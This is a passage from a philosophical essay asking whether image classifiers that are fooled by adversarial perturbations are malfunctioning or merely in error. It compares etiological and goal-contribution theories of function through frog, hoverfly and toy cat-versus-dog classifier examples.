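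Garson complained in earlier work that Millikan first denies functions to things that do not reproduce and then uses a second distinction to grant them functions. Roloff replies that this adds nothing to the theory, because an inherited function is the producer's own function, described with the circumstances specified. That answers the charge of inelegance, but not Garson's worry about how to tell which producer an item inherits its function from. For example, one region of the brain responds to written words, but writing is too recent for evolution to have shaped that region for reading. Garson points out that the region could inherit its function from a mechanism for recognising shapes, for communicating or for tracking correlations.

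A component can derive its function from whatever produced it, but a classifier's weights have more than one producer. The training algorithm lowers the loss, and a component that responds to faint patterns helps with that. The makers' whole procedure also produced the weights. If people adopted that procedure because it yields programs whose reasons volunteers can check, the same component would inherit the function of giving checkable reasons, which it cannot perform. Unless we have grounds for preferring the nearest producer, the training algorithm, derived functions bring back the disagreement about what the makers were trying to do.

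### Removing signals from the best classifier

If training does give functions to the parts it stabilises, we can ask what the part of the classifier that responds to invisible signals contributes. In the two-signal example, we can remove a signal by setting its weight to zero. We don't need to retrain the classifier, because the other weights are still the best ones for the remaining signals.

| Signals left in | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Errors in 10,000 | Average loss |
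|---|---|---|---|
| Ears and weak signals | 99.2% | 81 | 0.023 |
| Ears only | 95% | 500 | 0.199 |
| Weak signals only | 97.7% | 228 | 0.060 |

Removing the weak signals adds 419 errors per 10,000 inputs, and removing the ears adds 147. The invisible signals therefore do more than the visible one to reduce errors. The loss, shown in the last column, matters more for an etiological account because gradient descent responds to the loss and not directly to the number of errors. Removing the weak signals also raises the loss more, by 0.176 compared with 0.037 for the ears.

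Removing one weak signal would make the classifier lose only about two correct labels in a million, but even an advantage that small can explain why the classifier uses the signal. Training strengthened the weight on each signal individually, and together the ten thousand small weights became the most useful part of the classifier.

In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) distinguish normal functioning, normal conditions and fulfilment of function. A heart functions normally when it beats at a certain rate, is in normal conditions when it is correctly connected to veins and arteries, and fulfils its function when it pumps blood. If training gave a classifier's parts their functions, all three are present when the classifier labels an ordinary photograph of a cat. The program combines the signals in the proportions set during training, the photograph comes from the usual source, and the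 label is correct.

On this account, the classifier is functioning properly in the natural case. Using the invisible signals is its normal way of functioning because training stabilised that use. Ignoring them would be a departure from normal function, as when one chamber of a heart stops pumping. On the design-based account, by contrast, makers who wanted the classifier to use ears and whiskers had to count the same correct label as a failure.

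### What a real network would have to show

This inference is easy in the example because we know what every weight responds to. In a real network, we would first have to find a component that responds to a predictive pattern people cannot see. Features often share neurons, so removing one neuron could disrupt several features at once. It would be better to remove one direction in the network's internal activity and compare the effect with that of removing other directions of similar size. Without that comparison, a rise in errors might show only that removing any such direction harms the network.

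The errors would also have to rise on new, unaltered photographs. In Nakkiran's example with black and white squares, the network became fragile because it had learned wrong labels. Whatever memorised those labels lowered the training loss, so training would tend to keep it, but it didn't help classify new squares. A component like that may do what training kept it for without helping the program do what anyone wants.

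Even a clean removal test shows only what a component does now. An etiological function depends on why the component is there, and a component could have become useful by accident after training had shaped it for something else. The builders could save copies of the network during training and check whether the component grew as it began to lower the loss. They could also train the network again on photographs in which the pattern no longer predicts the label. If the component failed to appear, it was probably in the original network because it helped predict the label.

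The filtered training set in the 2019 experiments resembles this last test, but the results are inconclusive. Rebuilding the training pictures with a hardened classifier lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, but so did rebuilding them with an ordinary classifier, which should have kept the non-robust features. The two accuracies differed by only 2.3 percentage points, and rebuilding with the hardened classifier may also have removed other useful information.

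### When design and history disagree

An artefact can have functions from more than one source. Simion and Kelp give the example of a knife. Cutting is its design function because its maker meant it to cut. Cutting is also its etiological function, because earlier knives benefited their users by cutting, which helps to explain why there are still knives. This etiological function comes from the history of a type of product in use, not from training. The shelter's program could therefore have one function from its makers, another from the history of image classifiers, and a third from its own training.

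In the two-signal example, both histories lead to the same verdict. Image classifiers have presumably lasted because they gave people correct labels, and using the weak signals makes more of the labels correct. But the two histories can lead to different verdicts, as they do for the wolf detector that relied on snow. Training kept its response to snow because snow predicted the label in the training photographs. If wolf detectors last as a type, it will be because they find wolves. In the ranger's winter photographs, the component responds to snow as it did in training, but the program as a whole is bad at finding wolves. A product can therefore fail to function properly even when a component does what training kept it for.

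Simion and Kelp hold that etiological norms override design norms when the two conflict. They argue that reliably fulfilling its function matters most in a functional item, and the etiological norm describes the way of working that achieves this. They add that designers usually adopt a more reliable way of working once they discover it. Suppose the makers of a classifier intended it to use only the ears, but it also uses the weak signals and labels 99.2% of ordinary inputs correctly instead of 95%. If classifiers have lasted because they label inputs correctly, the etiological norm overrides the makers' requirement, and the classifier is functioning properly.

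This argument works best when the makers want the type to serve the same purpose it has served historically, and only the means are in dispute. A maker who believes that a thick blade cuts best should defer to centuries of experience with thin ones. The argument is less convincing when the makers deliberately chose a different purpose. Knives have lasted because they cut, but a stage knife with a blunt, retractable blade is not a defective knife. Similarly, makers may want a classifier to use visible features so that volunteers can check its reasons, and extra accuracy does not make those reasons checkable. Simion and Kelp could reply that stage knives and checkable classifiers are types of their own, with their own histories. But the first example of either would have a purpose before it had any such history, so the design norm seems to govern when the purpose is new.

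Dong-yong Choi questions whether functions create any norms at all, objecting that an AI system may have a design function or an etiological one without being obliged to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion answer that they never claimed an unconditional obligation. The norm they defend requires that a device fulfil its function when it functions normally in normal conditions. A satellite navigation device has the function of guiding drivers, but one that nobody installs in a car breaches no obligation, because it is not in normal conditions. One in a car that nobody drives is in normal conditions but is not functioning, so it breaches no obligation either. A copy of the shelter's program that sits unused on a disk therefore violates no norm. Whether an altered photograph counts as normal conditions is a separate question.

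The answer limits the obligation but does not explain where it comes from. Choi could accept this limit and still ask why a history of success should impose any obligation on the next device. Davies similarly sees no reason why the biological processes that preserve a trait should also set a standard for its descendants. Garson avoids the problem because, when he calls functions normative, he means only that an item with a function can fail to perform it. This is enough for the question of malfunction, since we can call a washing machine defective without supposing that it has an obligation to wash clothes.

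## Error without malfunction, from the frog to the altered image

If training gave the shelter's program the function of recognising dogs, its answer for the altered tabby was a mistake. But if training gave part of the program the function of detecting a pattern that photographs of dogs usually contain, that part made no mistake, because the attacker had added the pattern to the image. Philosophers have debated a similar choice since the 1980s, mostly using the example of a frog.

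### The frog and the pellet

A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark things that move past its eyes. They are usually flies, but a frog will also snap at a passing pellet from a BB gun. Flies and pellets both produce the same state in the frog's brain, which triggers the tongue. The philosopher Bergman lists the usual proposals for what this state indicates: a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving object. The frog is right about the pellet if the state indicates a small, dark, moving object, but if it indicates a fly or food, the frog is wrong even though its eyes, brain and tongue are healthy.

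An etiological theorist asks what the detector was selected for. Jerry Fodor argued that this question has no single answer. Suppose the flies near the pond are the only small, dark, moving things there. Snapping at flies then brings in the same meals as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so selection favours both equally.

The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. Pumping helped animals to survive and the noise of the heart did not, even though the two always occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that the frog is a harder case, because both properties helped to cause the detector's success. Ancestral frogs got food by responding to small, dark, moving things. Karen Neander gives the parallel example of a change in antelopes' haemoglobin that increased their uptake of oxygen. This let them live on higher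 ground, where the summer pasture was richer, so they were better fed. Every step in this chain helped the change to spread, and the history does not determine which step is the function.

Fred Dretske's version of the problem is more like an attack on a classifier because someone interferes deliberately. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. The magnets work perfectly throughout. Whether they mislead the bacteria depends on whether their function is to indicate low oxygen or the direction of the local magnetic field, and Dretske thought the bacteria's evolutionary history fitted either description.

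### What the frog needs and what it responds to

Millikan's answer starts with whatever uses the signal. In the frog, that is the machinery that catches prey, and its function is to feed the frog. Millikan then asks what had to be true when this machinery fed frogs in the past. Food had to be where the tongue went, so the signal represents food.

This answer relies on Millikan's technical term "Normal". Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, describes a Normal explanation as an account of how a kind of thing has historically performed its function. Normal conditions are the circumstances that the explanation has to mention. For a heart, they include a supply of oxygen, a closed circuit of vessels and regular electrical impulses. A complete explanation would also mention gravity, but only the least detailed explanation determines what a signal represents.

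On this account, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes an error, because its signal represents food and there is none. But nothing in the frog malfunctions. Its detector responds just as those of its ancestors did, and a condition that they needed for success is missing.

Neander looks instead at what the detector responds to. On her theory, a sensory system can have the function of responding to a particular cause by entering a particular state, which then represents that cause. A frog's eye responds to small, dark, moving things but not to their nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. The signal therefore represents something small, dark and moving, so the frog is right about the pellet.

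Neander's frog can still make mistakes. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a region deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

| What the signal represents | Healthy frog snaps at a pellet | Brain-damaged frog snaps at a hand |
|---|---|---|
| Food (Millikan) | Error, no malfunction | Error and malfunction |
| Something small, dark and moving (Neander) | No error, no malfunction | Error and malfunction |

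Neander's theory also allows error without damage, though the table might suggest otherwise. A healthy person may see a grey patch as reddish because of the colours around it. The visual system is then in the state it is supposed to enter in response to red, even though nothing red is there. So both theories allow a device that is working properly to make an error, and they differ only on which cases count as such errors.

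Paul Pietroski tried to settle the disagreement with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets them see red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to look at something red. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spread only because it kept the kimu away from them. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in a kimu represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski finds this incredible because a kimu might never have seen a snorf. He adds that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk toward it.

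Planting the flag is an attack, and both sides can explain the result. Pietroski says that the kimu correctly saw red, and Millikan can say that they wrongly took the place to be safe. So the fact that someone exploited a signal doesn't by itself show what the signal represents. Which description we choose may depend on what we want to explain. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's because, she argues, avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see red. Neander argues that her own description suits the science of vision, which explains how the brain first represents the visible surface of things. Similarly, the pattern will interest an engineer who wants to know why the tabby's label changed, while the shelter will want to know about the animal.

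### The same choice for a classifier

Suppose that training does give functions to a classifier's parts. In the two-signal example, one part adds up the ten thousand weak signals, and the final step uses the total to choose a label. On Millikan's account, the total represents what had to be true for this use of it to produce correct labels and so keep the weights where they are. The animal had to be of the kind the total indicated. A total on the dog side therefore represents a dog, and it is an error when an attacker's altered image of a cat produces it. The part still adds correctly, with the weights that training gave it, but one of its Normal conditions, that the weak signals agree with the animal, no longer holds.

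Following Neander, we ask what the part is sensitive to, and the obvious answer is the average of the weak signals. An attack of 0.04 gives each weak signal the same mean for cats that it ordinarily has for dogs. In its weak signals, an attacked cat is therefore statistically the same as a dog, so a detector of that pattern responds correctly to it.

A classifier that uses only the weak signals is right about most ordinary inputs and wrong about nearly all attacked ones if we score it as a detector of animals. It is right every time if we score it as a detector of the pattern, because it answers *dog* exactly when the average is below zero.

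| Function of the part that reads the weak signals | Natural case | Perturbed case |
|---|---|---|
| Tell cats from dogs | Correct, in Normal conditions | Error, no malfunction |
| Tell the pattern typical of cats from the one typical of dogs | Correct, whichever animal is in the photograph | No error, no malfunction |

In the natural case, the part succeeds under either function, but for different reasons. If its job is to tell cats from dogs, it succeeds because the ordinary tabby gets the correct label. If its job is to detect the pattern, it succeeds by reporting the pattern correctly, and the label is correct only because the pattern and the animal agree, as they usually do. They occasionally disagree in ordinary photographs too, and a part whose job is to detect the pattern makes no error there either. A shelter could fault only the program as a whole for those labels.

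Even a pattern detector can make errors under attack. Nakkiran's alterations fooled one classifier but added nothing a new classifier could use to learn the attacker's label. If such an alteration makes the shelter's program return *dog*, the image may not contain the pattern typical of dogs.

Neander's theory may not imply that the detector's function is to respond to pixels. She has to explain why vision represents objects and not the light that reaches the eye, since the eye responds to both. She answers that selection favoured the response to light because it was a means of responding to objects. If the texture of dogs' fur produces the faint pattern, the detector may likewise respond to the pattern as a means of responding to the fur. The altered tabby then causes an error, much like the grey patch that looks red, because the attacker produced the pattern and no dog's fur did. But if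 the pattern accompanies dogs for some other reason, perhaps because people tend to photograph them outdoors, fur would not be its cause. To say that the detector made no error, we have to assume that its function is only to respond to the pixels, and nobody has traced the cause of most real patterns.

### One mechanism, two purposes

We may not have to choose between the two functions. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, describes male hoverflies, which hover in one spot and dart after passing females, but also after pebbles, distant birds and midges. A male turns to intercept his target rather than flying straight at it, and the size of the turn depends only on the moving spot on his retina. It equals the spot's angle from the centre, minus a tenth of its angular velocity, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the spot is 30 degrees off centre and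 moving outwards at 100 degrees per second, the rule gives 30 − 10 − 180, a turn of 160 degrees away from it. This puts him on course to intercept anything with the size and speed of a female.

Millikan calls this the proximal hoverfly rule and holds that following it is one of the male's biological purposes. The mechanism spread partly because it made males follow the rule, which brought them together with females. A male that chases a pebble follows the rule perfectly but does not find a mate.

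We can describe the shelter's program in the same way. One of its parts responds to the pattern as training shaped it to, and the program uses that response to name the animal. When the program is given the altered image of the tabby, that part performs its function, but the program as a whole fails to name the animal correctly. Describing both functions seems better than describing either alone, because it explains both why an engineer finds nothing to repair in the part and why the shelter has the wrong label. It also keeps our verdict on the whole program from depending on which part we examine.

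### Whether "misclassification" is the right word

Someone might object that the program as a whole was never a dog detector. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) discuss an imaginary system, StopSignDetector, that makes a light blink when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. It was trained on photographs that people had labelled. Certain changes to a photograph, some too slight to notice, cause it to go wrong on a large scale. But Cappelen and Dever write that saying these changes cause misclassification "isn't really right, in the current context", because the system misclassifies a photograph only if it really was a stop sign detector. It may instead have been detecting some complicated structural property, S, that most of the photographs labelled as stop signs had and most of the others lacked, in which case the changes would reveal S.

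The words "in the current context" limit the passage, which on its own seems to be a philosophical argument that adversarial examples are not errors. Cappelen and Dever are examining a view they call No-Content-Just-Evidence, on which a system's output is evidence of a stop sign, as smoke is evidence of fire, but does not mean anything. They are sceptical of this view, and the remark is part of their case against it. Its proponents say that the system reliably detects stop signs. But if the output means nothing, they can go only on what the system tends to react to, and the altered photographs suggest that it reacts to S. Cappelen and Dever draw the remark from this view, not from a theory of content that they accept, and they suspect that a satisfactory version of the view would come very close to being a theory of content.

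They themselves hold that AI systems can have meaningful outputs and that we should explain this meaning by factors outside the system. This view allows us to call the changed label a misclassification.

They go too far in saying that the match between S and stop signs in the training photographs gives us no reason to rely on the system in new cases. Ordinary classifiers also do well on photographs that their builders kept out of training, which is some reason to expect the match to continue in photographs from the same source. The altered photographs show only that the match does not survive an attacker, and good results on the held-out photographs gave us no reason to expect that it would.

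### How the labels fix the target

If someone says that the system was only ever detecting S, the obvious reply is that its makers trained it with labels. Cappelen and Dever's opening example, a credit-scoring program called SmartCredit, supports this reply. Programmers judged its outputs against those of human credit assessors. The same network, trained on different data, might have learned to predict people's political affiliation. It was a credit scorer because of the standard its makers used to correct it.

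*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for researchers who interpret neural networks, considers a classifier that takes a raccoon for a cat. The classifier's internal state correlates with both cats and raccoons of that sort, so if we look only at correlations, we could say that the state represents "cat or that kind of raccoon" and that the classifier has made no error. We call it an error because we hold the classifier to the standard of picking out cats. A theory of function can supply such a standard from the classifier's own history, if we ask what training optimised the state for and not just when it occurs.

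The labels give us good reason to say that training aimed the program at dogs rather than at the pattern. Fodor would object that if the photographs labelled *dog* were also the photographs with the pattern, training optimised the program equally for both. But his argument assumed for simplicity that flies and small, dark, moving things always coincide, and dogs and the pattern sometimes don't. In the two-signal example, the weak signals point to the wrong animal in some ordinary inputs. The training data still record the correct animal for these inputs, so the loss goes up when the program follows the pattern. If the target had been the pattern, there would have been no error to correct.

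The labels in the training set do not determine what each part of the program is for. The program gets most of its labels right by detecting the pattern, just as a frog gets fed by detecting small, dark, moving things, and Neander's question about what the part is for remains open. The training labels also do not establish who decides the correct label for an altered image, which was not in the set.

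*Normativity* raises a further doubt about the word "error" by distinguishing malfunction from full misrepresentation, which requires something that can be true or false, such as a thought or a sentence. It argues that naturalistic theories explain only a mindless kind of misrepresentation and then treat it as the full kind. If the criticism is right, a history of training might explain why the answer *dog* was a failed performance, which is all the question of malfunction requires, without explaining why the answer was false. It would be false because the shelter's staff use the word *dog* to talk about dogs.

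### When attacks are common

So far, the program's errors on altered photographs have not counted as malfunctions because those photographs lie outside its Normal conditions. This reasoning may seem weaker as attacks become more frequent. If nine out of ten photographs that reached the pet insurer had been altered, it would be odd to call the unaltered one normal.

But a condition can be Normal without being common, as long as it helps to explain the past successes. Artiga gives the example of sperm, whose Normal conditions include the presence of an ovum, although very few sperm ever meet one. Similarly, the male hoverfly chases many things for every female he finds. The insurer's program got its weights from successes on unaltered photographs, and that history will not change even if many altered ones arrive next year. The program will then make errors without malfunctioning, just as a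 healthy frog goes hungry in a pond full of pellets.

Frequent attacks could change the program's function indirectly. If insurers kept replacing the programs that claimants fooled and buying the ones that withstood tampering, that resistance would help explain why the surviving kind of program was there. This would change the product's history, and it could happen even if engineers trained each copy the same way as before.

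Critics of Millikan have said that her theory includes too much in what a signal represents. A frog gains nothing from an infected fly, or from a healthy one with a crow nearby, so perhaps, on her theory, its signal represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. For the classifier, the equivalent would be "a dog, in a photograph that nobody has altered". The classifier would then be wrong to answer *dog* for a slightly brightened photograph of a real spaniel. Millikan replies that a signal can represent only what its producer can detect, and nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries the information that a fly is uninfected. Most classifiers likewise cannot detect alteration, so its absence is a condition of their success, not part of what their labels mean.

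The excuse also applies only to the conditions in which someone uses the program. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, notes that a device can also be produced under abnormal conditions, which may leave it unable to perform its function. Nakkiran's network for black and white squares, which memorised wrong labels, may be an example. If training normally works by fitting correct labels, an abnormal process left this network with a lasting fault, and we can reasonably call it defective. The shelter's program learned its invisible patterns from correct labels, so its fragility did not arise in the same way.

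### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training makes the altered photographs part of the classifier's history. Suppose engineers train the best classifier in the two-signal example this way, with an attack budget of 0.04. After an attack, each weak signal points on average to the wrong animal, so any positive weight on it raises the loss. Training reduces the ten thousand weights on these signals from 0.04 to zero and leaves the weight on the ears close to 2.94. The classifier now uses only the ears, and no part of it has the function of reading the weak signals.

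For this classifier, an attack within the budget no longer removes a Normal condition. During training, the classifier succeeded on inputs whose weak signals pointed the wrong way, so we cannot explain its successes by those signals pointing the right way. If a copy with scrambled weights changed its answer under a small attack, we could call that a malfunction, whereas the same change in the original classifier was only an error.

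However, a condition is not Normal just because it appeared in the training data. In 5% of inputs, the ears themselves point to the wrong animal. Training included such inputs, but the hardened classifier never labelled them correctly, so they do not help explain its successes. The same may be true of many of the attacked photographs that the hardened classifier in the 2019 experiments got wrong, so those errors do not show that it was defective.

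Malfunction is still possible on this account, because not every failure can be explained by a missing condition of success. Normal conditions are the ones that held in past successes, and a damaged item can fail even when all of them hold. For example, a copy of the classifier with scrambled weights could mislabel an unaltered image in which the ears and the weak signals are both ordinary.

In practice, adversarial training rarely removes every fragile signal, and what remains is harder to judge. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes "modern history" theories, on which recent selection determines an item's function. On these theories, an emu's small wings are not for flying, even though selection once favoured its ancestors' wings for that. If engineers train a program in the ordinary way, continue with adversarial training and stop before the old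 weights reach zero, the remaining response to invisible patterns is like the emu's wings. It exists because of earlier training, and recent training was removing it. When an attacker uses it to make the program label a cat as a dog, we can no longer excuse the program by saying that it used the pattern as it was trained to. The leftover response has lost its function and now interferes with one that the program has acquired, so it is much closer to a defect than anything in the shelter's original program.

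## Function as contribution to a goal

On the etiological account, the parts of the shelter's program got their functions from training, regardless of how people later use it. On the goal-contribution account, function depends on what the program regularly does now to serve somebody's purposes. Two copies with identical weights could therefore have different functions in different places, and only one of them might be malfunctioning.

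### Boorse and the typical member of a kind

*Health as a Theoretical Concept* (Boorse, 1977) develops this account for medicine. For Boorse, an organism has a goal if it tends to adjust its behaviour to changes in its surroundings in ways that keep producing the same result. Goals form a hierarchy. Cells make compounds that let a muscle contract, the muscle lets a spider spin its web, and the web helps the spider survive and breed. A part's function is its contribution to the goals at the top. A kidney removes wastes and keeps the bladder full, but only removing wastes contributes to those goals.

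Most behaviour benefits the individual, its genes and its species at once, so which goals count as top-level depends partly on biologists' interests. For physiology, Boorse chooses the individual's survival and reproduction. Once someone has chosen the goal, whether a kidney contributes to it is a question of fact.

A single lucky effect does not give a part a function. If a squirrel's tail snags in a crack and stops the squirrel from running under a car, protecting squirrels from cars does not become the tail's function. Claims about function describe what is typical in a reference class, which in medicine is usually an age group of one sex of a species. A person has a disease if some part works much less efficiently than is typical of that class. How much less is a matter of convention, and working more efficiently than is typical is never a disease.

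Boorse also requires parts to be ready to perform their functions on typical occasions. A haemophiliac whose family protects him from every injury still has a disease, because his blood would not clot if he cut himself. So Boorse, too, describes a standing defect, which may never lead to a failure.

### The goals of the people who use a thing

A classifier does not survive or reproduce, so Boorse's chosen goals do not apply to it directly. Maley and Piccinini, in *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms*, extend the account to artefacts by defining functions as "stable causal contributions towards the objective goals of organisms". These organisms can be the artefact's users. Their main examples of goals are biological, but *Functional Mechanisms*, a chapter by Piccinini, also admits any other goal that an organism pursues, which would include getting photographs into the right folders.

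The contribution has to be regular. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, imagine someone whose headache sends them out to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office. This doesn't give headaches the function of saving people from bombs. But the contribution doesn't need a history. A mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new kind of sugar has a function as soon as it helps feed the bacterium, and a newly invented gadget can have a function too. We can therefore ask what the shelter's program is for without first deciding whether gradient descent is a form of selection.

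Cummins's broader view counts any role that helps to explain a capacity of a larger system as a function. This makes malfunction hard to account for, because an item has such a role only if it can play it, so a part that loses the ability seems to lose the function as well. Dong and Piccinini avoid this result by basing a part's function on what parts of its type generally do. A failing heart still has the function of pumping because hearts in general help organisms to survive.

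A trait also has to perform its function at the right time and often enough. Garson and Piccinini (2014), in *Functions Must Be Performed at Appropriate Rates in Appropriate Situations*, define dysfunction as "the inability to perform a function at an appropriate rate in appropriate situations". Appropriate situations are the typical ones in which the trait contributes to survival or to the spread of the organism's genes. An appropriate rate is one that contributes enough in those situations. A stomach that digests nothing because it is empty is therefore not dysfunctional. For a classifier, the natural counterpart of the rate is the share of photographs it labels correctly. How large that share must be depends on what its users are trying to do.

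Elselijn Kingma found a case that this definition handles badly. A stomach full of food may stop digesting because the person is running hard or because a poison has paralysed it. The stomach contributes equally little to the person's goals in both cases, but only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning. In *Teleological Functions*, Piccinini accepts the objection and adds a condition about trade-offs. The runner's body has a limited supply of blood and sends it to the muscles, which need it more urgently. If a function needs performing and is not performed for some reason other than such a trade-off, there is a malfunction.

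The best classifier in the two-signal example involves a similar conflict, because the weights that make the best use of the weak signals on ordinary inputs also make it easy to fool. When ordinary inputs matter most, its poor results under attack are like the runner's stomach not digesting lunch during the run. The comparison is imperfect, since the stomach starts digesting again after the run, whereas the weights stay the same for every input.

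### One set of weights in two deployments

Suppose a family uses this classifier, which uses the ears and the ten thousand weak signals, to sort thirty years of photographs into cats and dogs. A pet advert website that bans puppy sales uses a copy with the same weights to block photographs of dogs. Nobody has a reason to tamper with the family's photographs, but some puppy sellers alter theirs so that the filter returns *cat*.

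Let q be the share of inputs that somebody has attacked. The classifier is right about 99.2% of ordinary inputs and 9.8% of attacked ones, so its overall accuracy is

0.992 · (1 − q) + 0.098 · q = 0.992 − 0.894q.

A classifier that uses only the ears scores 0.95 whatever q is. The two are equally accurate when q is 0.042/0.894, or about 4.7%.

| Share of inputs attacked | Ears and weak signals | Ears only |
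|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.2% | 95% |
| 1% | 98.3% | 95% |
| 4.7% | 95.0% | 95% |
| 10% | 90.3% | 95% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 95% |

The weak signals prevent about 42 mistakes per thousand photographs for the family. If a tenth of the uploads to the website are attacks, the same signals cause about 47 extra mistakes per thousand there.

The figure of 4.7% applies when all mistakes are equally bad. If a mistake on an attacked input does ten times as much harm as one on an ordinary input, the classifiers do equal harm when 0.042 · (1 − q) = 10 · 0.852q, or when q is about 0.5%. A website that faces a heavy fine for each puppy advert might do better without the weak signals even if only one upload in a hundred were an attack.

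The calculation also compares two fixed sets of weights. Someone who knew the share of attacks, q, could retune them, but that would hardly change the limit. When the ears indicate one animal and the weak signals very strongly indicate the other, the input is almost always either an ordinary one with misleading ears or an attacked one with accurate ears. The first kind makes up 5% of ordinary inputs, and the second makes up 95% of attacked inputs. Following the weak signals gives the right label for the first kind and the wrong label for the second. If attackers alter cats and dogs equally often, following the weak signals is therefore more accurate than following the ears only while 0.05 · (1 − q) is greater than 0.95q, which means q is below 5%.

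A harder problem is that the share of attacks depends on the filter. If the website switched to a filter that used only the ears, altering photographs in this way would stop working, and sellers would presumably stop doing it. The website might then count almost no attacks and decide to use the weak signals again, which would bring the sellers back. So q should be the share of attacks expected while the filter uses the weak signals.

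### How the verdict depends on the use

In the family's copy, the part that reads the weak signals regularly contributes to the family's goal, so reading them is its function. On the website, where a tenth of uploads are attacked, the same part makes the filter worse.

Rubner (2023), in *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions*, defines an item's function relative to a goal and a circumstance. The function is a typical way in which such items contribute to that goal in that circumstance. A polar bear's fur helps keep the bear alive in the Arctic by reducing heat loss, but it would not do so in the tropics.

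It makes more sense to judge the weak signals' contribution over the whole mixture of unaltered and altered uploads than to treat the two kinds as separate circumstances. Treating them separately could defend the website's copy under Rubner's definition, since the part would then have a function in one circumstance and not in the other, like the fur. But the filter cannot distinguish the two kinds, so the website has to keep or drop the signals for all uploads together.

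| Deployment | Natural case | Perturbed case |
|---|---|---|
| Family's photographs, almost no attacks | Success, no malfunction | Performance failure, no malfunction |
| Advert filter, 10% attacks | Success, but by a defective filter | Performance failure caused by the defect |

The verdicts on the filter depend on the assumptions that the website needs to catch altered photographs and that catching 9.8% of them is not enough. The verdicts on the family's copy depend on the assumption that it does not have to work under attack. The copy differs from the protected haemophiliac's blood, although both would fail if the occasion arose. Human blood typically clots when people are cut, so the haemophiliac's blood lacks the readiness to perform a function. Programs that sort family albums do not typically face attackers, so resisting attacks is not one of the copy's functions.

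The calculation uses the accuracy of each signal, the share of attacks and the goal of telling cats from dogs. It doesn't depend on whether people can see the signals. If people could see the weak signals but not the ears, every figure would be the same, so the website should still drop the weak signals and the family should still keep them.

The vendor might reply that the website bought the wrong tool, like someone who puts a clinical thermometer in an oven. The account can distinguish the two cases, because a clinical thermometer makes no regular contribution to roasting and so has no such function to fail at, whereas the filter regularly blocks unaltered photographs of dogs. But this answer lets things acquire functions, and therefore malfunction, rather easily. A table knife that turns most screws but slips on tight ones would count as a malfunctioning screwdriver. To avoid this conclusion,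 a defender of the account has to compare the knife with a kind of thing, and the verdict depends heavily on which kind.

### A weakness that every classifier shares

If the reference class is classifiers trained in the ordinary way, Boorse's test does not count the website's filter or any of the others as malfunctioning, because they all have the same weakness.

Boorse accepts verdicts of this kind about animals. People see worse in the dark than cats do, but that does not make us all night-blind. A person who cannot regrow a severed limb is not ill, because people do not regrow limbs, though the same inability would be a disease in a species that did. The body's failure to make insulin is a disease because people normally make it, but its failure to make vitamin C is not, because people normally don't.

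Boorse makes an exception for what his abstract calls "universal environmental injuries". If polluted air irritated everyone's lungs, for example, the irritation could be a disease even though it was typical. The classifiers' weakness looks less like such an injury than like our inability to regrow limbs, because ordinary training photographs do not take away a resistance that the classifiers would otherwise have had. To get some resistance from ordinary training, Ilyas and colleagues had to rebuild the photographs with the help of a hardened classifier.

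An animal's species largely settles its reference class, but someone has to choose the reference class for a product. Suppose we compare the website's filter with everything on sale as an upload filter. If ninety filters out of a hundred catch 9.8% of altered photographs and ten catch 95%, the website's filter is typical. If the proportions later reverse, it becomes defective. By the same test, the vendor could then cure the defect without repairing the filter, by buying up the better ones and withdrawing them from sale.

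Garson and Piccinini's definition is less vulnerable to this problem because they define the appropriate rate as one that contributes enough, rather than one that matches the typical rate. A hundred filters could all fall short of what websites need. But typicality still matters in their definition, because they define appropriate situations as the typical ones in which the trait contributes. If no filter ever caught an altered photograph, such photographs would not be an appropriate situation for filters, and missing them would not be a dysfunction. That seems right for a task that nothing can do. Once some filters regularly catch altered photographs, there is a good case for counting these photographs as an appropriate situation, even if those filters are a minority.

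A goal-contribution theorist must still choose a comparison class. Piccinini's *Function Drives Structural Development* ties functions to reference classes within a population. For artefacts, the theorist has a reason to define the class by use rather than manufacture, because the account derives functions from goals. A website operator who wants to block puppy adverts does not care how engineers trained the filters on offer. If the class is upload filters and some of them withstand tampering, the fact that all ordinarily trained classifiers share the weakness does not show that a vulnerable filter is working properly.

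### Whose goals count

The account still has to specify whose goals give an artefact its function. Capraru's *Teleological functional explanations* describes Bence Nanay's proposal that they are the goals of the artefact's users. Capraru prefers a historical theory, on which a thing's origin places it under a norm to produce certain effects and thereby help its originators reach the states they tend towards. A classifier's originators would be its makers. The filter's makers may want sales, while the website wants to keep puppy adverts out. A filter that blocks almost nothing under attack might still sell well, and so serve its makers' goal but not the website's.

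An honest seller of kittens has her own goal, which is to get her photographs through the filter. The filter that uses the weak signals wrongly blocks 0.8% of unaltered cat photographs, while the one that uses only the ears blocks 5%. If the website drops the weak signals to stop the puppy sellers, it will block about six times as many honest kitten adverts. The weak signals are therefore a liability for the website's goal but useful for hers.

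The puppy sellers are also users of the filter in a sense, since they submit photographs to it and plan around its answers. When the filter uses the weak signals, an altered photograph of a dog gets through 90.2% of the time, compared with 5% when it uses only the ears. The weak signals therefore contribute regularly to the sellers' goal. If the goals of any organism count, the filter's weakness has the function of letting puppy adverts through, much as a loose lock would have the function of admitting burglars.

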